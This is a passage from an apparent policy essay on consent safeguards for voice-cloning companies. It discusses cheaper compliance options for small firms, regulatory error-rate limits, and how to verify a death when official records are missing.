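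A policy built on the four treatments gives small companies cheaper options. The small voice company can refuse to clone the voices of dead people and public figures, and spend its money on one good check for everyone else. Regulators can help by setting a maximum error rate and letting companies choose how to meet it. They shouldn't exempt small companies altogether, because a clone made by a start-up harms its victim just as much.

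Excluding people without documents is a more serious problem for age and identity checks than for consent. The voice match in the first two clauses requires only a working microphone, not a passport or a legal name. The bereaved granddaughter needs a record of the death, which may be hard to get if her grandmother died in a war or in a country with poor records. In that case, the company could accept a signed statement from a doctor, religious leader or local official who knew the family. Staff would have to judge whether to trust it, and would sometimes be wrong.
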